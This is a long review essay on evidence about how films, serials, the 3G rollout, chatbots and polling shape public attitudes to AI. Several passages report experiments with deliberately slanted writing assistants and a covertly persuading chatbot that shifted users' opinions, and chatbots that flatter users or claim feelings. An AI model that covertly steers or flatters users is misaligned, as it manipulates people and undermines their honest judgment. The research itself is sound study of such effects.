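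This is only partly convincing. Most people who remembered bombed cities lived in Europe and Asia, while the film's first audience was American. But its viewers did know what a missile was, which governments had them and roughly what one would do to Kansas City, so the film only had to make them imagine the destruction. A film about AI also has to explain why anyone would build a machine that could kill people, how it would get out of control and why nobody could switch it off. A viewer who rejects one of these steps can enjoy the film and still dismiss the danger.

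Most people who saw *The Day After* saw it on the same evening and could assume that their colleagues had too. The best-known video by 80,000 Hours took months to reach 10 million views, and its viewers couldn't tell whether people around them had seen it. If shared awareness matters as much as Paluck thinks, 10 million views spread over months may have less effect than 10 million people watching on one night, even if each person understands the subject equally well.

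The best evidence that a warning film changed behaviour comes from economist Grant Jacobsen's study of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change. Jacobsen examined sales of voluntary carbon offsets, which people buy to compensate for their own emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50 percent in US zip codes within ten miles of a screening, relative to zip codes further away. Purchases in the two groups were similar at other times, so it is less likely that cinemas had simply chosen places where people were about to buy more.

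Gore's film led more people to buy carbon offsets, but Jacobsen found little evidence that those people bought another a year later. A burst of action can be enough for a campaign to pass a law if it comes at the right moment, but passing a law, unlike buying an offset, requires other people to cooperate. The American cap-and-trade bill died in the Senate four years after the film came out.

### What carries over to AI

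The successful serials held their audiences for much longer than a typical online video does. The *New Dawn* groups heard about 16 hours of the programme over the year, while viewers of 80,000 Hours' first video watched for an average of nine minutes. Attendance in Rwanda stayed at 35 or more of the 40 people in each group, partly because the researchers came to them. Globo had almost no competition, whereas a video about AI has to compete with everything else on YouTube, including advertisements for AI. Long exposure may not always be necessary. The Indian results appeared within a year, though they are less reliable, and Gore's film worked in under two hours, but the behaviour it encouraged didn't last.

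Organisations that warn about AI could hardly afford to make a soap opera. The 2008 paper on Brazil puts the cost of one episode of a Globo novela at around $125,000, and a novela has well over a hundred episodes. For comparison, 80,000 Hours spent about $160,000 on its first video. Persuading the writers of an existing serial to add a storyline about AI would be far cheaper, and viewers would already know the characters.

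Familiar characters are a second feature of the successful serials. Globo set its stories in recognisable places and had its characters celebrate holidays on the same days as the audience. In Rwanda, listeners nicknamed accused killers in their own community after the programme's villain. The AI 2027 scenario is mostly about companies, governments and computer systems, which audiences are less likely to recognise from their own lives. On YouTube, presenters whom viewers have watched for years are a partial substitute for familiar characters. This is an argument for ControlAI's practice of paying established creators, although viewers who trust a presenter like Hank Green will also take his doubts seriously.

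The outcomes that changed were also things people could do themselves. Women could decide to have fewer children, young Nigerians could go to a clinic, and Rwandans could disagree at a meeting. Much of how people use AI is also within their own control. If a popular soap opera spent several months showing a teenager confiding in a chatbot and withdrawing from his family, parents who watched an episode could talk to their own children that evening, and a researcher could count how many did. A company could encourage adoption in the same way with a storyline about a grandmother who learns to use a chatbot and books her own hospital appointments.

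Superintelligence is a much harder subject for this kind of drama. A viewer can email a politician, but one email has no visible effect, and the behaviour of a few companies and governments matters most. The broadcast studies are therefore better evidence for efforts to change how people use AI than for efforts to change who controls it. They don't rule out media helping with the second aim, since even *The Day After* may have made nuclear war more salient, but falling birth rates in Brazil aren't evidence that a film will produce a treaty.

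Paluck suggests that campaigns to change norms work best when they strengthen ideas already present in a culture. Rwandans had long honoured cooperation and marriage between groups, and Brazilian families were already getting smaller. If most people already think AI is moving too fast, as Wiblin believes, a programme that showed ordinary characters saying so might encourage viewers to say it too. If Miotti is right that the public doesn't yet know about the danger, drama will have less existing belief to strengthen, and in Rwanda the explicit lessons about the causes of violence were the part that failed.

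There is much less direct evidence about AI on screen. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from 2024 suggesting that the television series *Black Mirror* influences public discussion of technology. But people could easily mention an episode to express a fear they already had, so an increase in such talk wouldn't show that the series had made anyone more afraid. Trippenbach and colleagues also worry that films like *The Terminator* help people picture a loss of control but make it look like something that happens only to action heroes. If so, a more spectacular film could leave its audience less worried, even if it entertained them more.

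Researchers could test films and serials about AI with existing methods. For a cinema documentary such as *The AI Doc*, they could follow Jacobsen and compare emails to politicians from places near a screening with emails from places further away, then check again a year later. For a serial, they could follow Paluck and recruit, say, 60 parents' associations. Half would watch a drama about children and chatbots, one episode a month, while the other half watched a drama about road safety. After a year, the researchers would ask parents what they thought of AI companions and what they believed the other parents thought. They could then attend the next school meeting about chatbots and count how many people spoke.

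## Studies of how technologies change culture through use

The soap operas in Brazil and Rwanda worked by telling stories, but OpenAI and Mozilla expect culture to change as people use products. They think people will take up a new tool, find that it makes some things easier, and gradually come to think and behave differently. Researchers can test this with many of the methods they use to study broadcasts.

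### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The best evidence from an earlier technology concerns 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse the web freely on their phones. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined data on 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared how opinion changed in regions where coverage grew quickly and regions where it grew slowly, using 2,232 regions in total. La Ferrara and colleagues had used the same approach for Globo's signal in Brazil.

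The comparison can still mislead if phone companies build first in places that are already losing faith in their governments. Guriev and colleagues found no sign of this, since confidence did not start to fall in a region before 3G arrived. 3G also spread more slowly in regions with more lightning, because power surges make networks more expensive to run. Lightning has no obvious connection with opinions about the government, so they used it in a separate analysis, which confirmed the main result. Older 2G networks, which carried little more than calls and texts, did not reduce confidence. Nor did 3G change confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet.

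In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained 3G over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51 percent. If the effect is proportional, confidence would fall by about six points in a region that went from no coverage to full coverage.

The effect depended on what people could read online. In countries that censored the internet, 3G increased internet use but did not reduce approval of the government. 3G reduced approval most where the government controlled newspapers and television but did not censor the internet. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval rose. When a real corruption scandal broke, people in regions with 3G were more likely to notice it.

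3G changed opinion largely by carrying other people's messages, even though the companies that built it had no message of their own. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to change culture just by building a technology, because the result may depend on what users find on it. The political consequences were also hard to foresee. Across 102 European elections, a decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region, while right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Green parties and other nonpopulist opposition parties gained nothing. Guriev and colleagues can't fully explain why only populists benefited, since news of corruption should have helped any party out of power.

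### Words that spread from chatbots into speech

ChatGPT launched online on 30 November 2022 and had more than 100 million users within two months. Because it did not spread gradually from region to region, researchers have had to look for changes that little else could have caused.

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase", far more often than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined whether people had begun to use these words in speech. They studied podcasts because written texts may contain words pasted from a chatbot. They have since expanded the study to 824,634 episodes that software classified as unscripted conversation, the latest from April 2026.

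Yakura and colleagues estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44 percent higher than the synthetic control predicted. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. They also repeated the test on these words with 28 false release dates and found almost no effect on average. This makes the result much more convincing than the one for *16 and Pregnant*, where an effect also appeared at many dates before the show existed.

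The use of "delve" rose by only about 9 percent in podcasts of all kinds and fell slightly in sports podcasts. It declined almost everywhere from the middle of 2024. By early 2026, it was 35 percent below the predicted level in the general sample. By then the press and social media had made "delve" notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than before.

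Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

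People copy one another's words in conversation to a similar extent, so the individual effect isn't unique to AI, but it is new for millions of people to talk to the same few systems. However, three minutes is a short test of memory, and podcasters may have picked the words up from each other or from articles that a chatbot helped to write. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words typical of chatbots were becoming more common in talks at machine learning conferences, though some speakers may have been reading out text written with a chatbot's help.

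The podcasts are good evidence that users can pick up habits from a product without anyone intending it, but this habit is a very minor one, because a person who starts to say "meticulous" has not changed their mind about anything.

### Writing assistants and opinions

AI writing assistants can change their users' opinions as well as their writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to suggest arguments for one side. The assistant influenced the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

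*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* extended this to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two later experiments with 2,582 people. A participant might type "In my view", and the assistant would offer to finish the sentence with an argument against executions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without it. About three quarters of those who received suggestions thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

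The suggestions had less effect when participants read them as ordinary text, so writing with them seems to matter. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. A suggestion appears just as the writer is deciding what to say next, so it influences which idea they pursue, much as newspapers influence which issues their readers think important. The evidence for this explanation isn't strictly causal, but the explanation fits the experiments' finding that warning people about the bias did not protect them. By contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning did help people who were about to talk to a persuasive chatbot. People can prepare to resist an argument they expect, which makes it easier to resist than a plausible ending to their own sentence.

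The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose and questioned people right after they had finished writing. Ordinary use may have much less effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on a universal basic income had little effect on those views after eight weeks. But most people seldom give a chatbot a reason to bring up basic income. Someone drafting a letter about the death penalty has to think about the issue throughout, so a slanted assistant has many more chances to influence them.

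AI can also distort what people believe about each other. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI, then asked 11,091 others to guess what the writers were like. The writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and privileged when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these impressions when they learned of them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text.

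This could affect perceived norms even if no writer's opinion changes. Suppose a town asks residents to comment on a proposed data centre, and most are mildly against it. If they all use a chatbot to polish their comments, each may read the others' comments and conclude that their neighbours are furious. Politicians will likewise get a less accurate picture of public opinion if people who follow Wiblin's advice let a chatbot sharpen their posts about AI.

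The effects may also differ between countries. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about cultural topics with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions changed the Indian participants' writing more, making it more Western in style and content, while the Americans gained more in efficiency.

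With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment measured only what people wrote while the suggestions were on the screen. To find out whether their culture had changed, researchers would need to give them the assistant for some months, then take it away and see whether they still wrote in the Western style. The experiment with "mug" and "cup" suggests that some of the style might remain.

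### A writing tool for petitions

Change.org, the largest website for online petitions, accidentally provided a better test of AI writing in everyday life. In 2023 it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada had access to it ten weeks before writers in Australia did. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions and used the delay as a natural experiment. They estimate that writers with access to the tool used it for more than half of their petitions.

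The texts changed immediately. Access to the tool added about 55 words to petitions, whose median length had been 110. Petitions also became more alike and about one and a half school grades harder to read. Plain verbs such as "stop" and "let" had been the most common in titles, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. People who rated a sample of petitions thought those produced with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive.

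But the petitions were no more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days barely changed, and the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.55 to 7.74). Only about 28 percent of all petitions reach ten signatures, so this is a loss of roughly one in six. If the tool harmed only the petitions written with it, the drop among those petitions was larger, perhaps eight or nine points. The tool also didn't bring in more petition writers.

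Corpus and colleagues checked their finding on people who had written more than one petition. Among those who got the tool between their first petition and their second, the share of petitions with an early comment fell from 30 to 25 percent. This is weak support, because second petitions tend to do worse anyway, and the odds of a comment fell even more for people who had the tool both times. The Australian comparison is more reliable, and the results held when the researchers added New Zealand and India as comparisons.

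They suggest three reasons why better writing did not lead to more signatures. The drafts may have had less substance, and their titles were in fact less specific. Readers may have suspected AI, though nothing on the website indicated it during those ten weeks. Or people may have cared less about a petition they had barely written, and so shared it with fewer friends. The last explanation seems the most promising, because petitions get most of their signatures through sharing outside the website, and the text matters only to people who have already received the link.

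Well-written petitions tended to do better before the tool arrived, but Corpus and colleagues found that this relationship weakened or reversed afterwards. A long, careful petition had presumably been a sign that its author was committed enough to promote it, but the tool lets anyone produce one, committed or not. The same could happen with emails to politicians. If a campaign's supporters let a chatbot write theirs, a legislator's staff may receive more eloquent emails but learn less about how much the senders care.

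### Whether using AI makes people like it

Companies that want the public to accept AI hope that using it will make people like it more, and surveys seem to support them. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports on a poll of 3,727 UK adults, analysed for the Tony Blair Institute, which wants the government to speed up adoption. Among people in work, 56 percent of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26 percent of weekly users. Weekly users were also 20 percent more likely to see it as an opportunity for society, after controlling for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity.

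Gilbert and Zandermann admit that the link could be circular, because people who already like AI have more reason to use it. Something else could also cause both the use and the positive attitudes. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 8,806 people in six European countries, found that people with lasting trust in political institutions, especially the European Union, had more positive attitudes to AI. If such people are also quicker to try new technology, polls will show that users like AI even if using it did not change their opinions. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between users and non-users in a panel of 12,224 Americans, with users more often young, male, well paid and educated. The institute's analysis controlled for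 these traits but not for trust in institutions.

The opposite claim is also flawed, because it rests on a comparison between age groups. *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) bases its headline on a Pew Research Center survey in which young Americans used AI the most and were the most likely to expect it to harm society. This does not show whether users are more negative than non-users of the same age. Suppose 60 percent of young users and 80 percent of young non-users expect harm, compared with 30 percent of older users and 50 percent of older non-users. Then users are more positive than non-users in both age groups, even if young people use AI most and dislike it most. The mistake resembles the one that Enns found in research on rich and poor voters.

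National figures show that using AI doesn't by itself make a population optimistic about it. Pew found that 49 percent of Americans used chatbots in 2026, but only 16 percent thought AI would be good for society. Two years earlier, when Pew asked about the next 20 years, 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, according to The Next Web (2026). Experience with chatbots may have made some people more favourable towards AI while layoffs at technology companies made others less so.

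*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed the same 124 employees of a US state transport department before and after they tried AI tools at work. Afterwards, fewer of them worried about accuracy and privacy, and more worried about their jobs and skills. This makes sense because a tool that works well is a greater threat to the person whose work it does. The study had no comparison group, so news about layoffs could also explain the increased worry about jobs.

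Experiments can rule out such explanations. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had people use ChatGPT in a laboratory for three 20-minute sessions and found that this made them more accepting of AI. The effect was greatest among people who were guided to explore the chatbot without a practical task. People in this group also became more inclined to believe that technology will solve the world's major problems. An office worker who uses a chatbot to summarise invoices may therefore change less than someone who spends an evening asking it about the future. Groups that let the public explore AI in order to warn them about it may make some visitors more enthusiastic instead.

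*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues.

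| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who talked with AI about impersonal subjects every day for a month became no keener to confide in it, so use alone was not enough to change this preference. The trial had no group that went without AI, but the impersonal group is almost as good a comparison for this question. A bigger concern is that the groups' initial preferences differed by up to 11 points, a gap that would rarely arise by chance in groups of about 330 people. More than 60 percent of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, and dropout may have made the groups unequal. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference, which reduces the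 problem but may not remove it.

They also ran two shorter experiments in which people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. Talking to a person changed preferences more than talking to the AI did. The share who preferred AI fell by nearly 17 points among those who talked to a stranger, while it rose by only about two points, from about 68 percent, among those who talked to the AI. The conversations with strangers went better than many participants had feared, since they found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected.

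None of this shows whether using AI makes people want less regulation or think better of AI companies. Someone who regularly confides in ChatGPT may still vote for a candidate who promises to regulate OpenAI. To test for an effect, researchers would need to give AI to a random half of a group of non-users and ask everyone about policy some months later. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows that such a trial is feasible. It assigned some people to chat with Replika, an AI companion, and others to a daily task without AI, but it studied their social lives rather than their opinions of AI.

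The trial could be done with a few thousand people if using AI has a large effect on attitudes. Suppose researchers offer free lessons and a subscription to half of the participants, and 20 percent of that half start using AI weekly because of the offer. If use explained the whole 30-point gap in the Tony Blair Institute's poll, the share who see AI as a risk to society would be six points lower in that group, and about 1,100 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If use explained only a third of the gap, the difference would be two points, and the researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group.

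### What builders can steer

Companies can choose their chatbots' tone. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points higher than the colder ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to four points, but users of the warmer versions were sadder when the conversations ended and more interested in having AI companions in future.

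Tone also affected what people thought AI was. Users of the warmer versions saw the chatbot more as a friend and less as a tool, and after four weeks their beliefs about whether AI is conscious had shifted. Hou and colleagues had found that describing AI in human terms made little difference to readers, so using a humanlike chatbot for a month may affect beliefs more than reading eight pages that describe AI that way. However, the warmer versions also claimed to have feelings and experiences, and some of the change may have come from users being persuaded by those claims.

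Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train chatbots on people's reactions to short conversations, and that these reactions overstate how much users will like a warm chatbot a month later. A company that relied on such short tests would choose more warmth than its customers eventually want, and might unintentionally lead them to become attached to the chatbot. Some attachment may form whatever the company chooses. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, found that people in every experimental group felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on.

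Market pressure limits the other choices. When Röttger and colleagues trained a model to reduce the distortions that writers had objected to, writers became less willing to accept its text. A company that represents its users accurately may lose them to a competitor that flatters them. OpenAI could easily remove "delve" from its models because few customers would miss it.

Defaults are probably the most powerful tool a builder has, because they affect people who never make a choice. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page saw a text box that launched the AI tool automatically, and they could no longer choose to start a petition without it. Corpus and colleagues suggest making the tool a little less convenient, for instance by asking people to write more about their cause first, so that they feel the petition is their own. Petitions would then probably contain fewer words like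 "implement", but nobody has tested whether they would get more signatures.

Mozilla's theory requires that people who use a trustworthy product come to demand trustworthy products from other companies, an effect that none of these experiments measured. Researchers could test this by giving one group a chatbot that keeps conversations private by default and another group a chatbot that doesn't, then offering both groups a new product a few months later and comparing how many people in each check its privacy settings.

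Companies could easily run such tests, since they already try new features on some users first. Change.org did this for about six months before fully releasing its AI tool. Corpus and colleagues had to exclude those months from their analysis because they did not know which users had been given the tool.

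## Surveys of public attitudes and what explains their movement

If warnings, films or chatbots have changed many people's minds about AI, national polls should show the change. A poll can't detect the effect of one ordinary video, but asking the same question for years shows when opinion moved and in which groups. Researchers can use that timing to check part of David Sacks's charge that AI safety campaigners turned Americans against the technology, since a campaign can't have caused a change that came before it.

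### One large jump

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the percentage who gave each answer in each survey, with the survey dates.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
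|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points, or about 36 million US adults, between Pew's December 2022 and August 2023 surveys. ChatGPT had been public for less than two weeks when the first survey began. The changes since August 2023 are small enough to be sampling error.

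Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do. The change in wording can't explain the jump, because Pew had already switched to the present wording by December 2022 and got almost the same answer as in 2021.

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who say it does more harm fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, about where it had been in 2023. Quinnipiac University's polls show a similar recent change. In March 2026, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely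 to harm them* (2026). That comparison starts in the same year as Gallup's low, so some of the rise may also be a return to earlier levels. A campaign to turn the public against AI would therefore look more successful if measured from 2025 than from 2023.

Poll answers about the speed of AI development show no clear movement during 2026. In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. The polling firm YouGov found 71 percent in a poll covered in mid-May by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 65 percent around the start of June (YouGov, 2026). In late September the figure was 64 percent in a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin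 of error of 2.9 points. Relying on a single comparison is risky because, if an AI company had run advertisements in late May, it could have credited them with the six-point drop between YouGov's two polls.

### How questions change the answers

Roser compared five recent American surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

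Even good surveys disagree about how far negative views of AI outnumber positive ones. In Gallup's survey, 52 percent said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 39 percent said it does more harm and 9 percent said it does more good, a ratio of more than four to one. Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, and its results were 55 percent to 34 percent, less than two to one. The questions differ in subject, but Gallup's middle answer probably explains much of the gap, since mild optimists seem more likely to choose it than mild pessimists.

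Pollsters also have to decide whether to let people say they don't know. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that her team often offers "not sure" on questions about AI, and that up to about a fifth of people choose it on some of them. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which offered "not sure", 16 percent chose it, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 27 percent said about right and 8 percent said too slow. The share who said "too fast" was nearly the same in both polls. This suggests that people without a view tend to say the pace is fine when they have to pick an answer, though the polls were seven months apart.

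A survey question can also introduce respondents to a danger they hadn't considered. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 percent said they were somewhat or very concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. But someone who had never thought about it might answer "somewhat concerned" just because the possibility sounds bad.

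People's attitudes to AI depend on what it is used for. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to support AI that helps doctors make a diagnosis and to distrust AI used for surveillance. Answers to a question about "AI" in general therefore depend on which use comes to mind. If the news moves from chatbots to data centres, the average answer may become more negative even though nobody has changed their mind about either. The review also found that researchers had hardly ever asked the public about artificial general intelligence, so campaigners against superintelligence have few earlier results against which to measure their progress.

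### Concern and priority

The most useful evidence on salience comes from the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below war, unemployment, climate change and mental health among the problems facing them. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

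In AP-NORC's survey, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But people rated each goal separately, so they could call everything important, whereas Seismic had people compare AI with other problems. Wiblin is therefore right that most Americans already think AI is moving too fast but don't necessarily care much about it. Seismic's survey is 17 months old, though, and data centres have since become an issue in several major American election campaigns, so AI may rank higher today.

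A 2026 forum post, drawing on the same survey, states that Seismic found concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic researchers, describe this concern as "holding steady", with around 60 percent of people concerned in various polls.

The paper is the better guide to what Seismic found. Seismic's interviews all took place in one month, so they can't show a two-year fall unless they are compared with another organisation's poll, which would have had its own questions and sample. Counting different answers in the two polls could easily produce a fall of this size. In Quinnipiac's poll on human survival, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned, but only 38 percent were very concerned. Comparing the first kind of figure from 2023 with the second kind from 2025 would make concern appear to have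 halved even if it hadn't changed. Whether or not the 36 percent figure came from such a comparison, it isn't evidence that the public has stopped worrying. "Steady" is also a loose description, since it rests partly on comparing Seismic's survey with a 2023 British government survey.

### Differences between countries

Americans are among the most pessimistic about AI in Ipsos' international comparison. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans think AI's effect on society today is mixed, while 35 percent call it negative and 10 percent positive.

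More broadly, Gallup found that people tended to fear more for the future in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, a pattern it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, because rich countries also have more office jobs that AI could do.

Anxiety about AI's effect on work is more widespread than anxiety about AI in general. Across 37 countries, more people expect AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Most AI safety groups campaign in the United States and Britain, so they probably did little to cause this expectation.

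### Rival explanations

At least five other explanations for hostility to AI compete with Sacks's. Each predicts when attitudes would worsen and in which groups.

| Explanation | When attitudes should worsen | Who should change most |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from safety groups | After the open letters of 2023 and the online campaigns of 2025 and 2026 | News readers first, then young people who watch YouTube |
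| Fear for jobs | When layoffs or more capable models make the news | Workers more than retired people |
| Data centres and power bills | From about 2025, as local disputes spread | People near the sites, whatever their party |
| Harmful incidents | Abruptly, after each incident | People who identify with the victims, such as parents |
| Distrust of technology companies | When the companies change their political allies | Opponents of the party the companies support |
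| Direct use | As more people take up AI | Users more than non-users |

Most of these explanations fit the 2023 jump badly. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 among both older groups. People over 65 changed at least as much as any other group, though they have the least reason to fear for their own jobs. Direct use can't explain the jump either, because only about half of Americans used chatbots in 2026, even after a sharp rise since 2024. There is also no sign of a party pattern. Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, the same as in the country as a whole (Pew Research Center, 2025).

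People of every age and party did hear the news. In those eight months, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. This period offers the strongest support for Sacks's view, because many newspapers and broadcasters covered the letter and the statement. But they also reported what ChatGPT could do and whose work it might replace. If Pew had repeated its question in early March 2023, before the letter appeared, the result would have shown how much concern had already risen.

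Search data count somewhat against Sacks. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both the letter and the statement. This isn't decisive, because people can absorb a warning from television without looking it up. Campaigners may have caused some of the 2023 jump, but nobody knows how much. Any effect would also have come from letters signed by well-known researchers, not from the video-makers and grassroots groups that donors have since begun to fund.

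The overall line is flat after 2023 because two changes partly cancel out, one of which concerns age. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56 percent to 52 and then 47 over the same years. Gallup found a similar rise among the young, with 47 percent now saying AI does more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024.

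Sacks could also point to young people, who use YouTube and TikTok the most, but half of their 16-point rise had occurred by June 2025, when campaigns for mass audiences had barely started. The other eight points represent about 4 million of the roughly 50 million American adults under 30. Even at the 22 percent persuasion rate that the Existential Risk Observatory reported for its own material, campaigners would have needed to reach about 18 million young Americans who weren't already worried. The most popular AI safety video had about 10 million views from people of all ages around the world. All the channels together might have reached enough people to contribute to the rise, but probably not to cause most of it.

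Fear for jobs better explains the change in concern about AI among adults under 30. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent between 2024 and 2026, more than in any other age group. Gallup's figures on the same subject rose by 13 points in a single year. Many adults under 30 are looking for their first job and would have good reason to notice if employers had stopped hiring. But the explanation fails for people aged 50 to 64, who became less concerned about AI overall even as the share expecting job losses rose slightly, from 69 to 72 percent. The prospect of job losses may alarm people early in their careers more than people close to retirement.

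Since 2023, Democrats have also become more concerned about AI than Republicans. Pew found that Republicans had long been more worried, but their concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. By June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap is wider on some other questions. In September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

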